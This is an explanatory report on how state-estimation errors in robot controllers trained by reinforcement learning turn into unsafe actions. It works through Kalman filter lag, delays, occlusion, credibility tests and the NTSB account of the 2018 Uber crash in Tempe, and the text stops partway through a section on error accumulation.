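# Reliability of State Information for Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Changing Environments

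## What a learned controller knows about the world

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control a machine by trial and error. The program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and adjusts its settings to make high-scoring actions more likely. Researchers have used it to make robots walk, handle objects and play football. The trained program is called a controller, and it converts sensor information into motor commands many times a second.

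Errors in a controller's state information lead to errors in its commands. Cameras have blind spots, rangefinders give noisy readings, and the surroundings can change between a measurement and the motors' response to it. A controller can therefore carry out the action it learned for an empty corridor while a trolley stands two metres ahead. Anyone who wants to judge whether such a machine is safe has to trace the information from sensor to action.

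### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical model of a control task is the Markov decision process. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, a set of lecture notes from Yonsei University, sets it out with a robot that has to dock at a station. The *state* is the collection of facts about the robot and its surroundings that, together with the robot's action, determines what happens next, or at least the probabilities of what happens next. For the docking robot two numbers are enough: its position relative to the station, p, and its velocity, v. The *action* is an acceleration command, a. If h is the time between one command and the next, the state changes like this:

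p′ = p + hv + noise

v′ = v + ha + noise

A *reward* is a number that scores each step. Lee's reward for the docking robot is −(q₁p′² + q₂v′² + q₃a²), where the designer chooses the positive weights q₁, q₂ and q₃. The robot loses points for being far from the station, moving fast and accelerating hard. A *policy* is the rule that maps the state to an action. Training searches for a policy with a high expected *return*, which is the sum of the rewards over a whole run.

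A state is Markov if, given the current state and action, earlier history adds nothing to a prediction of the future. A single distance reading is not Markov, because it is the same for a robot parked 1.5 m from a wall and a robot moving at 2 m/s at that distance.

In most current work the policy is a neural network, a function with many adjustable parameters θ. The simplest training method of the family that Lee describes, called REINFORCE, runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and records the return Gₜ that followed each action aₜ. It then moves θ in the direction given by the average, over episodes, of

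Σₜ γᵗ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability (strictly, for continuous actions, the probability density) that the policy gives to action aₜ in state sₜ, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The effect is to make actions more probable if a high return followed them. The program then throws the batch away and collects a new one. Newer methods add a second network, the *critic*, which predicts the return and so makes the updates less noisy. None of them needs the equations of motion, only the ability to run episodes. They also give no guarantee that every action is safe, as Lee points out.

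Physical episodes are slow and sometimes break the robot, so most training takes place in a simulator. The simulator holds the true state in memory, including exact velocities, contact forces, and the precise position of every object. Roboticists call this information *privileged* because the finished robot will not have it. *Echo* (2026), a method for training policies that act on camera images, is typical. Its critic and an auxiliary policy use the privileged state during training, while the policy that goes onto the robot receives only camera images and other sensor readings. Lee warns against accidentally mixing the two kinds of information. A policy that has learned to rely on a simulator's exact contact signal will perform very well in simulation but poorly on a robot that lacks that signal.

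### State, observation and estimate

A Markov decision process assumes that the controller always has the true state, but a real robot has to estimate it from sensor readings. The *state* is the actual condition of the robot and its surroundings. An *observation* is what the sensors deliver at one moment. A *state estimate* is the value that software called the *estimator* computes from the observations and passes to the controller. If an obstacle is 1.50 m away, a rangefinder might return 1.62 m, and an estimator that combines this with earlier readings and the wheel speed might arrive at 1.55 m. The *estimation error* is then +0.05 m.

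*Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2016) introduced 31 simulated tasks, 15 of which required a learned policy to act without the full state. Some of these tasks supplied positions but no velocities. Others added random noise to the observations and a delay to the actions, or changed the physical properties of the machine from one episode to the next. In all 15, the policy had to infer the missing information from past observations and actions.

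The standard model for this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought it from operations research into artificial intelligence. A POMDP has the states, actions, transition probabilities T and rewards R of the ordinary model, plus a set of possible observations and an observation function O, where O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observation o when action a has led to state s′. The controller then consists of an estimator, which computes a *belief*, and a policy, which uses that belief to choose an action. The belief assigns a probability to every possible state, given all past observations and actions.

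Passing on only the most likely state is simpler than passing on a belief, but it leaves out how uncertain that state is. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot lost in an office building. Its sensor readings may show that it is almost certainly in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. Reporting one floor omits the other possibility, and averaging the two gives a floor where the robot almost certainly is not. A belief keeps both possibilities, so a policy that receives it can respond to the uncertainty, for example by driving to a sign and reading it. A correctly computed belief also contains all the information in the history that is relevant to the current state, which restores the Markov condition.

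The estimator updates the belief b after each action a and observation o in three steps:

1. Predict. Use the dynamics to work out where each possible state could have led: b̄(s′) = Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s).
2. Weight. Multiply each result by the likelihood of the observation, O(s′, a, o).
3. Normalise. Divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The University of Chicago's *Class Meeting 03*, a lesson in a robotics course, applies this to a door that is either open or closed. The robot starts with no information about which state the door is in. Its camera reports "open" with probability 0.6 when the door is open and 0.2 when it is closed. First, the robot does nothing and the camera reports "open". Then the robot pushes, which opens a closed door with probability 0.8, and the camera reports "open" again.

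| Step | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Predict (no action) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight by "open" | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 |
| Normalise | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Predict (push) | 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.95 | 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 |
| Weight by "open" | 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 | 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 |
| Normalise | 0.983 | 0.017 |

Two readings from a rather poor camera, plus one push, raise the probability that the door is open from 0.5 to 0.983. Much of that increase comes from the push, so the final probability depends heavily on the model of what pushing does.

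With two states, this calculation takes a few lines of arithmetic. Over continuous positions and speeds, the sums become integrals, and finding the best action for every possible belief is usually impractical. Working robots therefore use simplifications, such as a Kalman filter, which reduces the belief to a best estimate and a measure of its spread. Another common simplification is to give the policy the last few observations and actions instead of a belief. Lee notes that this short history can reveal motion, but it is not guaranteed to contain everything that matters.

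### Two designs

Engineers connect sensors to a learned policy in two main ways. In the first, a separate estimator turns sensor readings into named quantities, such as the position of an object, and the policy acts on those. In the second, often called *end-to-end*, one network maps raw sensor data to motor commands.

A small humanoid robot at the University of Wisconsin–Madison uses the first design. In *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates*, Gao, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026) taught the robot, a NAO, to dribble a ball into a goal. Kalman filters on the robot estimate its position and the ball's. Because the ball often leaves the camera's view, the learning system also receives a flag for whether the ball is visible, the time τ since the last sighting, and a reliability value. The reliability value is 1 while the ball is in view and then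 decays as exp(−τ/0.5 s), falling to 0.37 after half a second and 0.14 after one second.

The team trained on the physical robot, with no simulator to provide the true state, so they had to compute the reward from the same unreliable estimates the controller received. An error in the ball's estimated position could register a goal that never happened, so the researchers counted real goals separately. In the final test, a version with a learned memory scored from all five starting ball positions within the four minutes allowed for each goal, while a version that acted only on the current estimates scored from none. Both versions received the same estimates, and the gap between them is wide, though five attempts is a small sample.

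In *One Phase Is Enough*, Marangola, Bronars and colleagues (2026) trained an end-to-end policy entirely in simulation and ran it on a physical Franka arm at MIT. The policy ran 20 times a second, using input from a wrist camera and the arm's joint readings. It inserted a peg into a hole with 2 mm of clearance in 66.7% of attempts and pushed a T-shaped block onto a target in 76.7%. The success rates in simulation were 15.7 and 22.6 percentage points higher, respectively.

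The same team also tried a popular alternative, in which a teacher policy learns using the simulator's true state and a camera-based student then learns to copy the teacher. The students' success rates on the physical arm were only 23.3% and 30.0%. Marangola and colleagues say this is because the teacher may act on information that the camera images don't contain, and because imitation seems to generalise less well to new conditions.

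Both robots are laboratory machines, not commercial products. According to Marangola and colleagues, most learned policies that had successfully moved from simulation to hardware relied on compact estimates from carefully engineered perception software.

Lee's comparison of the designs is fairly even. Named quantities make learning and debugging easier and can be used in safety checks, but the policy performs worse when the estimates are wrong. The end-to-end network avoids a brittle hand-built estimator but needs more training data and testing. Its designers still have to make sure that the images or the network's memory contain the hidden quantities that matter. For a safety analysis, the design with named quantities has a large practical advantage because an engineer can check its estimated distance to an obstacle with a tape measure, while an end-to-end network may contain no such estimate.

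### Why moving surroundings make it harder

In the Chicago exercise, an open door stays open. Suppose instead that a passer-by shuts the door after the belief that it is open has reached 0.983. The odds in favour of "open" are then 57 to 1, and each "closed" reading only halves them, because the camera reports "closed" with probability 0.4 for an open door and 0.8 for a closed one. It takes six "closed" readings in a row before "closed" becomes more likely, and the camera will sometimes wrongly report "open", which delays this further.

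A better model would include the passer-by. If the estimator assumes a 10% chance at each step that somebody shuts the door, the same run of "closed" readings lowers the probability of "open" to 0.79, then 0.55, then 0.33, so three readings are enough to make "closed" more likely. But with no new readings, the probability of "open" now falls below one half after seven steps, even if nobody has touched the door. An estimator has to discount old information at roughly the rate at which the world changes, and few designers know that rate well.

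Cornell University's *Motion models*, a set of robotics lecture slides, lists environmental changes that the state leaves out among the typical ways the assumptions behind the belief update fail. The slides add that estimators using this update have proved surprisingly robust in practice. That is somewhat reassuring for small or slow changes, but not for objects the model cannot represent. If the possible states include only walls and shelves, a person stepping out from behind a shelf has probability zero. That probability stays zero however clear the observations are, because the update only multiplies it by the likelihood of each new one.

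An end-to-end network's training covers a limited range of situations, even though the network has no explicit list of states. In simulation, Marangola and colleagues changed the objects' mass and size, the starting positions and the camera view, and pushed on the arm. Their policy's success rate fell by about 14%, and the copied students' success rate fell by about 42%. These changes were moderate, and none brought an unexpected object into the scene.

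Simulators can hide part of the difficulty. Lee explains that many of them advance the physics only after the policy has returned an action, whereas the real world keeps changing while the network computes. A policy that runs 10 to 50 times a second leaves 20 to 100 milliseconds between updates, and a robot moving at 2 m/s covers 4 to 20 cm in that time.

### A robot that has to stop

In a simple invented example, a robot drives at 2 m/s towards an obstacle and can brake at 2 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/(2a) = 4/4 = 1.0 m, and stopping takes one second. The state consists of the true distance d to the obstacle and the robot's speed. A rangefinder supplies the observations, and an estimator turns them into an estimated distance d̂. The estimation error is e = d̂ − d, so a positive error means the obstacle is closer than estimated.

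The policy was trained in a simulator with a reward that penalized collisions heavily and lost time lightly. It brakes fully when d̂ falls to 1.5 m and keeps braking until the robot stops. This threshold came from training and was not programmed, so an engineer has to test the policy to find it.

If the robot overestimates its distance to the obstacle by e metres, the true distance when braking begins is 1.5 − e metres. Braking takes 1.0 m, so the robot stops 0.5 − e metres short of the obstacle. With a perfect estimate it stops 0.5 m away, and with an overestimate of 0.3 m it stops 0.2 m away. With an overestimate of 0.5 m it stops just touching the obstacle, and any larger overestimate causes a collision. Underestimates only waste time. If the estimate is 0.5 m too short, the robot stops 1 m from the obstacle.

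The policy can therefore overestimate the distance by 0.5 m and still stop in time, provided that the speed is right, the brakes respond at once and the obstacle stands still. If the obstacle is a cart rolling towards the robot at 0.5 m/s, it uses up that whole margin during the one second of braking, even if the distance estimate was perfect when braking began.

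## How state estimates go wrong when the surroundings move

A cart that rolls towards the braking robot can also make the robot misjudge the distance between them. Many robots estimate such distances with a Kalman filter, which handles random sensor noise very well but works much less well when the designer expected an obstacle to stand still and the obstacle moves.

### The Kalman filter step by step

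For a single distance, the filter stores an estimate, d̂, and a variance, P. The variance describes how widely the errors should scatter if the filter's model is right. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in metres, like the distance itself. If the errors follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, about 95% of them lie within two standard deviations of zero.

Each time step has three stages. *The Kalman Filter*, a section of an online textbook, gives the one-dimensional equations, which look like this for the braking robot:

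1. Predict. The robot has driven vh metres closer, so the predicted distance is d̂⁻ = d̂ − vh. Wheel slip and other unmodelled motion make the prediction less certain, so the variance grows: P⁻ = P + Q. The designer chooses Q, the *process noise*.
2. Compute the gain. K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + R), where R is the variance of the sensor's readings. The gain lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far a new reading moves the estimate.
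3. Correct. If the sensor returns z, the new estimate is d̂ = d̂⁻ + K(z − d̂⁻) and the new variance is P = (1 − K)P⁻. The difference z − d̂⁻ between reading and prediction is the *innovation*.

Suppose the predicted distance is 1.80 m with a variance of 0.09 m², and the rangefinder, whose variance is 0.01 m², returns 1.60 m. The gain is 0.09/0.10 = 0.9, so the estimate moves nine tenths of the way from the prediction to the reading, to 1.62 m. The variance falls to 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009 m², a standard deviation of about 0.09 m. This is slightly below the sensor's 0.10 m because the prediction adds a little information.

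If the rangefinder then returns nothing for five steps, the filter can only predict. If each prediction adds 0.05 m², the variance rises to 0.009 + 5 × 0.05 = 0.259 m². The standard deviation is then 0.51 m, about as large as the robot's safety margin. When readings resume, the gain is 0.96, and a single reading brings the standard deviation back to 0.10 m.

The same equations supplied the position estimates for Swift, a racing drone with a reinforcement learning policy. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) report in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* that Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. The drone estimated its position from its camera and motion sensors, but this estimate drifted in fast flight. A Kalman filter estimated the drift in three directions and how fast it was changing in each. Whenever a neural network detected one of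 the racing gates, whose positions were on a map, the filter updated its drift estimate, and the software subtracted the drift from the position estimate. To set R, the team shifted the detected corners of each gate slightly, 20 times, and measured how much the calculated position changed.

### When the obstacle starts to move

The two variance equations contain P, Q and R but not the reading z. The reported variance therefore changes in the same way whatever the sensor returns, even if every reading contradicts the prediction.

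Suppose the robot takes ten readings a second in a corridor where its designer expects nothing to move. The only uncertainty in the prediction is a little wheel slip, so Q is 0.0001 m². The gain settles at 0.095 and the reported standard deviation at 0.031 m. These figures are correct for a stationary obstacle, and the low gain helps by averaging out the sensor noise.

Then the obstacle, a parked cart, starts to roll towards the robot at 0.5 m/s. At every step the true distance shrinks by 0.05 m more than the filter predicts, and each correction removes less than a tenth of the discrepancy. The filter overestimates the distance by 0.30 m on average after one second and by 0.41 m after two. The error levels off at 0.48 m, about fifteen times the standard deviation the filter reports, which stays at 0.031 m throughout.

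A Kalman filter responds more slowly to changes in the surroundings when its process noise variance, Q, is smaller. *An Introduction to the Kalman Filter* (Welch and Bishop, 2004) shows that the gain approaches zero as the predicted variance does, so new readings have less effect on the estimate. With Q set to zero, the hundredth reading would move the estimate by only about 1% of the difference between that reading and its predicted value.

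Raising Q reduces the lag but makes the estimates noisier. At a gain of 0.9, the filter would trail the cart by less than a centimetre, but the standard deviation of its estimates would be 0.095 m for every obstacle, including the stationary ones. A more thorough remedy is to add the obstacle's speed to the state so that the filter can estimate it too. This takes several successive readings and works best when the speed changes slowly.

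### Types of estimation error

A lagging filter is one of many sources of error. The table lists the main types by how the estimates differ from the true distance and by what happens to the filter's reported variance.

| Type of error | Pattern | Reported variance |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | Scatters around zero, each error unrelated to the last | Correct if R is correct |
| Bias | Keeps the same sign and size | Does not include it |
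| Drift | Builds up gradually until a landmark corrects it | Grows if the model includes drift |
| Staleness | Proportional to closing speed, zero when nothing moves | Does not include it unless the filter uses time stamps |
| Dropout | Can grow from the last reading onwards | Grows at the rate set by Q |
| Occlusion | Grows while the object is hidden, or jumps to the object in front | Grows only if the software registers the gap |
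| Wrong association | Jumps by the distance between two objects | Stays small |
| State-dependent noise | Scatter widens in certain conditions | Too small in those conditions |
| Correlated errors | Long runs of one sign, or several sensors wrong together | Too small |

Independent noise, from sources such as electronic jitter in the rangefinder, is the least troublesome type of error because averaging reduces it. If single readings have a standard deviation of 0.10 m, the mean of ten has a standard deviation of 0.032 m. Averaging does not reduce bias. If a technician mounts the rangefinder 5 cm behind the position in the software's geometry file, all ten readings are 5 cm too long, and so is their mean.

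Drift arises when an estimator adds up small movements and their errors add up too. If a robot measures its travel by counting wheel turns and the wheel radius it uses is wrong by 1%, its estimate is off by 0.1 m after 10 m. Camera-based estimates drift at racing speeds because the image changes so much between frames that the software loses the features it was following, as *AlphaPilot*, a paper on an earlier racing drone, explains. Kaufmann and colleagues also blame motion blur.

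Delay makes state estimates stale. Alves Neto (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*, defines an observation delay of τ by the equation oₜ = sₜ₋τ, so the observation that arrives at time t describes the state at time t − τ. For the braking robot, the error in its estimated distance to the obstacle is the delay multiplied by the closing speed. At 2 m/s, a delay of 0.15 s gives an error of 0.30 m. If the obstacle also approaches at 1.5 m/s, the closing speed rises to 3.5 m/s and the error to 0.53 m. While the two are getting closer, the robot always overestimates the distance, which is more dangerous than underestimating it.

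Software can correct part of this error if the measurement has an accurate time stamp. The robot knows its own speed, so it can subtract the 0.30 m it has driven since the measurement. The other 0.23 m depends on the obstacle's speed, which the robot may not know. Faster electronics reduce both parts. Swift's total delay from sensing to command was 40 ms, compared with an average of 220 ms for expert human pilots, but a drone at 100 km/h still covers 1.1 m in 40 ms.

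Delays also vary. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (Wikman, Proutiere and Broman, 2026) divides the total delay into the time to deliver an observation, compute an action, and apply it. The last part is unknown when the policy chooses an action, because the command has not yet been sent. In the paper's WiFi delays, successive values were related, so a designer who treats each delay as an independent draw from a fixed distribution will underestimate how long a period of long delays can last.

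Networks lose packets, which causes dropout. The five-step gap in the earlier example was fairly harmless because the filter detected the missing readings and raised its variance. If the sensor's software fills gaps by repeating the last value, the filter treats each copy as a new measurement, so the variance stays small while the information gets older.

An occlusion occurs when something blocks a working sensor's view. If a person walks between a rangefinder and a shelf, the rangefinder accurately measures the distance to the person instead of the shelf. Occlusion also tends to coincide with danger, since a person behind a parked van cannot be seen until they step out.

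Besides measuring distances, a tracker must match each reading to an object, and it sometimes gets the match wrong. In *Quantifying Robot Localization Safety*, Abdul Hafez, Duenas Arana and colleagues (2020) treat this as a fault, a rare error that the Gaussian noise model leaves out. Their other examples include moving landmarks, and unmapped objects that the software mistakes for mapped ones. In their equations, a fault shifts the average error away from zero but does not affect the variance. They conclude that variance alone is not a sufficient measure of safety when such faults can occur.

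Most trackers use a *validation gate*, which rejects any reading too far from the prediction. A gate will usually stop the software from confusing an obstacle at 1.5 m with a shelf at 3 m, but it helps little in a crowd, where the wrong person may be 20 cm from the right one.

For many sensors, no single value of R is correct. A vision network is usually less accurate in conditions that its training images covered poorly, and its errors often grow with distance. In *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise*, Walia, Black and colleagues (2025) model a distance reading as z = (1 + p)d + v, where d is the true distance, p is a random proportional error and v is ordinary noise. If p has a standard deviation of 5% and v has a variance of 0.01 m², the readings have a standard deviation of 0.51 m at 10 m and 0.125 m at 1.5 m. A filter with R fixed at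 0.01 m² would be badly overconfident at long range, so their modified filter lowers its gain there. Walia and colleagues tested it only in simulation, and the straight-line relation between error and distance is an approximation.

Correlated errors are harder to average out than independent errors of the same size. If readings have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the mean of N readings is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]. With σ² = 0.01 m² and ρ = 0.5, the mean of ten readings has a standard deviation of 0.074 m, more than twice the 0.032 m for independent errors. Averaging a million readings would reduce the standard deviation only to 0.071 m.

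Weather can make state estimates less accurate. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Perturbation-mitigated USV Navigation with Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a boat with a learned steering policy and kept the pattern of sensor noise the same throughout each trip, reasoning that conditions such as sea state change little in that time. Sensors can also share an error. Low sun dazzles two forward-facing cameras at once, and a filter that treats their errors as independent will halve its variance without justification. Yan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation*, list this kind of omitted dependence among the main reasons a reported uncertainty can be too small.

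### Testing the reported uncertainty

An estimator is *credible* if its evidence and model justify the uncertainty it reports and that uncertainty matches its actual errors. An accurate estimator can fail this test, while a rangefinder with errors of 2 m passes if it reports a standard deviation of 2 m, even though it is too inaccurate for a robot to use for braking. Integrity concerns whether the errors are small enough for a given operation, and it needs a separate calculation.

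Engineers look for two properties: the errors should average zero, and their variance should equal the reported variance. The usual test statistic when the truth is known is the *normalised estimation error squared*, or NEES. For a single distance it is

NEES = e² / P

where e is the estimation error. An error of 0.19 m with a reported standard deviation of 0.095 m gives a NEES of 4. For a credible filter the average is 1, or d for a state with d components.

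A finite number of runs will not average exactly 1, so the test needs a tolerance. *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (2025) uses the standard tolerance. If the filter is credible, the sum of the NEES values over N independent runs follows a chi-square distribution with N × d degrees of freedom. For 50 runs of a credible one-dimensional filter, 95% of averages lie between 0.65 and 1.43. *Weak in the NEES?* (2018) calls a filter optimistic, or overconfident, if its average is above the range and pessimistic if it is below.

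NEES requires the true state, so it can be used only in simulation and in tests with an external measuring system (Chen, Biggie and colleagues, 2023, *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization*). Kaufmann and colleagues had motion-capture cameras around the race track, and compared Swift's estimates with the cameras' measurements over about 50 seconds of flight.

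Even with the truth available, one number cannot separate the possible faults. Yan, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Credible Uncertainty Quantification under Noise and System Model Mismatch*, derive the expected NEES, which for a single distance is (σ² + μ²)/P, where σ² is the actual variance and μ the bias. Four invented estimators illustrate the problem:

| Estimator | σ² (m²) | μ (m) | P (m²) | Expected NEES |
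|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Overconfident | 0.01 | 0 | 0.005 | 2 |
| Biased | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 2 |
| Biased, with too large a variance | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 1 |

The case in the last row occurs in practice. The 2025 team analysed data from a radio tag that measured its distance to eight fixed anchors, with motion capture as the reference. During six periods when the tag was almost still, the position estimates were biased and most of the reported measurement uncertainties were too large. The NEES test classified four of the periods as credible and the other two as overconfident. The team's own procedure first checks whether the errors are symmetric about zero, then subtracts the average error and examines the spread of what remains. Its results matched the team's diagnosis in five periods, but it detected only the bias in the sixth.

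NEES has two further limitations for the braking robot. Squaring removes the sign of the error, so a dangerous overestimate scores the same as a harmless underestimate of equal size. Averaging can also hide a rare large error. If 999 runs average 0.9 and one run scores 100, the overall average is 1.0, even though the error in that one run was ten standard deviations, or nearly a metre when the standard deviation is 0.095 m.

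During normal operation nobody knows the true distance, and engineers use the *normalised innovation squared*, or NIS. It compares each reading with the filter's prediction:

NIS = (z − d̂⁻)² / (P⁻ + R)

The expected NIS is again 1 for each number the sensor delivers. As *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (2021) explains, a higher average indicates that the filter is overconfident or substantially biased, and a lower one indicates that it is pessimistic. A robot can monitor its filter by averaging NIS over a sliding window of recent readings, the classical method that *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020) describes.

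This works fairly well for the rolling cart. Once the cart moves, the expected NIS rises from 1 to 11 within a second and eventually to 26. A test over a window of ten readings with a 95% tolerance would typically raise an alarm after about six readings. By then the estimate is 0.21 m too long, but the alarm comes well before the error reaches its maximum.

Other errors leave NIS unchanged. If the rangefinder always reads 0.30 m too long, the estimate settles at the same offset, so the predictions agree with the readings and NIS still averages 1, as it would for a correct estimate. A constant delay of 0.15 s at a steady 2 m/s produces the same offset, and NIS does not reveal it until the robot changes speed. To find such errors, an engineer needs a tape measure or a second sensor that does not share the fault.

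Validation gates distort NIS in another way, because they discard the largest innovations before anyone computes the average. Or (2025), in *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters*, works out by how much. For a credible filter with two-dimensional readings, NIS should average 2. If the gate accepts 95% of valid readings, the accepted ones average 1.685. If two readings fall inside the gate and the tracker takes the one nearer to the prediction, the average drops to 0.91, and with ten candidates it drops to 0.19. (The calculation treats all the candidates as equally valid readings, which they seldom are in a real crowd.)

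These low averages can mislead automatic tuning. In a simulation by Or, a tracker adjusted R to push the average NIS of the accepted readings towards 2, and it settled on about 80% of the true noise level. Correcting the target for the effect of the gate raised the estimate to 104%. The NEES should have been 4 for this four-component state, but it was 4.96 before the correction and 4.40 after it. A filter can therefore have a satisfactory NIS and still be overconfident about the state.

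A gate can make a filter that lags behind the rolling cart lose track of it completely. In the one-dimensional example, a 95% gate rejects innovations larger than 0.21 m. The average innovation reaches that size half a second after the cart starts to move, so the filter then discards about half of its readings, and these are the ones that show the cart's approach most clearly. Each rejection lets the error grow, which causes more rejections. Accepted readings never have a NIS above 3.84, however wrong the estimate is, so the share of rejected readings is a much better warning sign.

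### The Tempe crash

Normalized estimation error squared (NEES) and normalized innovation squared (NIS) both assess a track, the continuous record of one object's estimated position and motion. They are little help if the software keeps deleting the track and starting another. The software in a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group did this in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, before the car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road.

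No reinforcement learning policy steered the car. It had a modular driving system that detected objects with lidar (laser ranging), radar and cameras, classified them, predicted their paths and planned around them. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

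| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
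| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman early enough and continued to detect her until the impact as she walked steadily towards the car's lane. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. With only one position and no speed, it predicted after most of these changes that she would stay where she was.

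The system also mispredicted the pedestrian's path when a classification lasted long enough for a new history to build up. It expected the "vehicle" or "bicycle" to travel along its lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. It could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only for an object that it continually classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

By a rough calculation from the logged speeds, the car still had room to stop 2.6 seconds before impact, when it was 50 m away and needed about 42 m within Uber's own limits on automatic braking. When the system predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car no longer had room, since it was about 22 m away and needed about 40 m.

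The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that an object keeps its tracking history when its classification changes.

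## How an estimation error becomes an unsafe action

An estimation error does no harm until a controller acts on it. The harm then depends on the policy, where the machine is, and above all how long the error lasts. Overestimating the distance to a wall by 0.3 m changes nothing for a robot 10 m away, but at 1.5 m it uses up most of the braking robot's margin.

### A single step

Suppose the true state is s and the estimation error is e. The policy receives s + e and outputs π(s + e), whereas with a perfect estimate it would have output π(s). The difference is the *action error*:

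η = π(s + e) − π(s)

Heim and Spröwitz (2018), in *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, use this equation to convert sensing errors into motor errors. A robot with perfect motors and a wrong state estimate moves exactly as it would with a correct estimate and motors that are off by η. If the policy is a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant, π(s) = Ks + k, an estimation error e produces an action error Ke, so a limit on the estimation error also limits the action error in every state. For other policies, they point out, nobody can guarantee such a limit in advance.

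How large an action error a machine can tolerate depends partly on its body. Heim and Spröwitz simulated two springy running legs whose controller chooses a landing angle for each step. With a simple straight spring, no policy could guarantee avoiding a fall if the landing angle could be off by more than 10.75° in either direction. With a jointed leg and a spring at the knee, the limit was 20°. This difference came from the leg design, before any policy was trained.

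For neural networks, the usual way to limit the action error is a *Lipschitz bound*. A number L is a Lipschitz constant of the policy if

|π(s + e) − π(s)| ≤ L|e|

for every state and every error. Suppose a policy adjusts a robot's speed gently, with L = 4 m/s² per metre. An error of 0.1 m in the distance then changes the commanded acceleration by at most 0.4 m/s².

The same bound gives almost no information about the braking robot. Its policy goes from no braking to 2 m/s² when the estimate reaches 1.5 m. If the network makes this change over 1 cm, L is at least 200 m/s² per metre, and the bound for a 0.1 m error is 20 m/s², ten times what the brakes can deliver. If the change is instantaneous, no L exists. Yet at 3 m the same error has no effect. A single Lipschitz constant describes only where the policy is steepest, and an engineer also needs to know where else it is steep and how often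 the robot operates near those places.

### Switches between manoeuvres

An error near the braking threshold makes the robot brake early or late. An error near a switch between two manoeuvres can be worse, because it can make the robot alternate between them, which may be unsafe even if each manoeuvre is safe on its own.

*Hysteresis-Based RL* (de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw, 2022) shows how measurement noise can cause a collision. In its simulation, a vehicle moved forward at constant speed towards an obstacle that it could pass on either side. The researchers trained it with DQN, an algorithm that predicts the return of each available action and chooses the action with the highest prediction. Because the layout was symmetric, the policy learned to pass on the left from any position left of the centre line and on the right from any position right of it. When the researchers added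 noise of magnitude 0.1 to the measured sideways position, vehicles that started 0.15 to either side still passed the obstacle. A vehicle that started on the centre line received readings that were sometimes on one side and sometimes on the other, so its steering commands cancelled out and it drove straight into the obstacle.

Here the action error is as large as the choice of actions allows, however small the estimation error. According to de Priester and colleagues, arbitrarily small noise can produce this behaviour. The problem is not peculiar to DQN or to a short menu of actions either. In their other example, a policy trained with the popular algorithm PPO, which can output any speed between two limits, had to move a point around a circle to a target. When the point started exactly opposite the target, the noise pushed it alternately clockwise and anticlockwise, and it stayed near where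 it had begun. (A rule that makes the controller keep to its choice until the estimate is well past the boundary prevents this.)

Some designs contain such switches explicitly. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Self-Driving Decision-Making without Reliance on Labeled Driving Data* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a highway driving policy in which a master network chooses between staying in lane, changing left and changing right, and a separate network steers for each. The steering networks output small changes in the wheel angle instead of the angle itself, which prevents sudden jerks. This does not smooth the master network's choice, so a car near the boundary between two choices could still start a lane change, abandon it and start again.

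### Errors in a loop

A controller acts many times a second, and each action error moves the machine slightly away from the path it would have followed with perfect estimates. For small deviations in one dimension, the deviation Δ changes like this:

Δₜ₊₁ = ρΔₜ + cₜ

Here cₜ is the displacement that the latest action error causes, and ρ is the fraction of the old deviation that remains after the controller responds. The table shows the deviation after 100 steps when the displacement is a constant 1 cm per step and when it is random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 cm.

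| ρ | Constant displacement | Random displacement (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 cm | 2.3 cm |
| 1 | 1 m | 10 cm |
| 1.05 | 26 m | 4.1 m |

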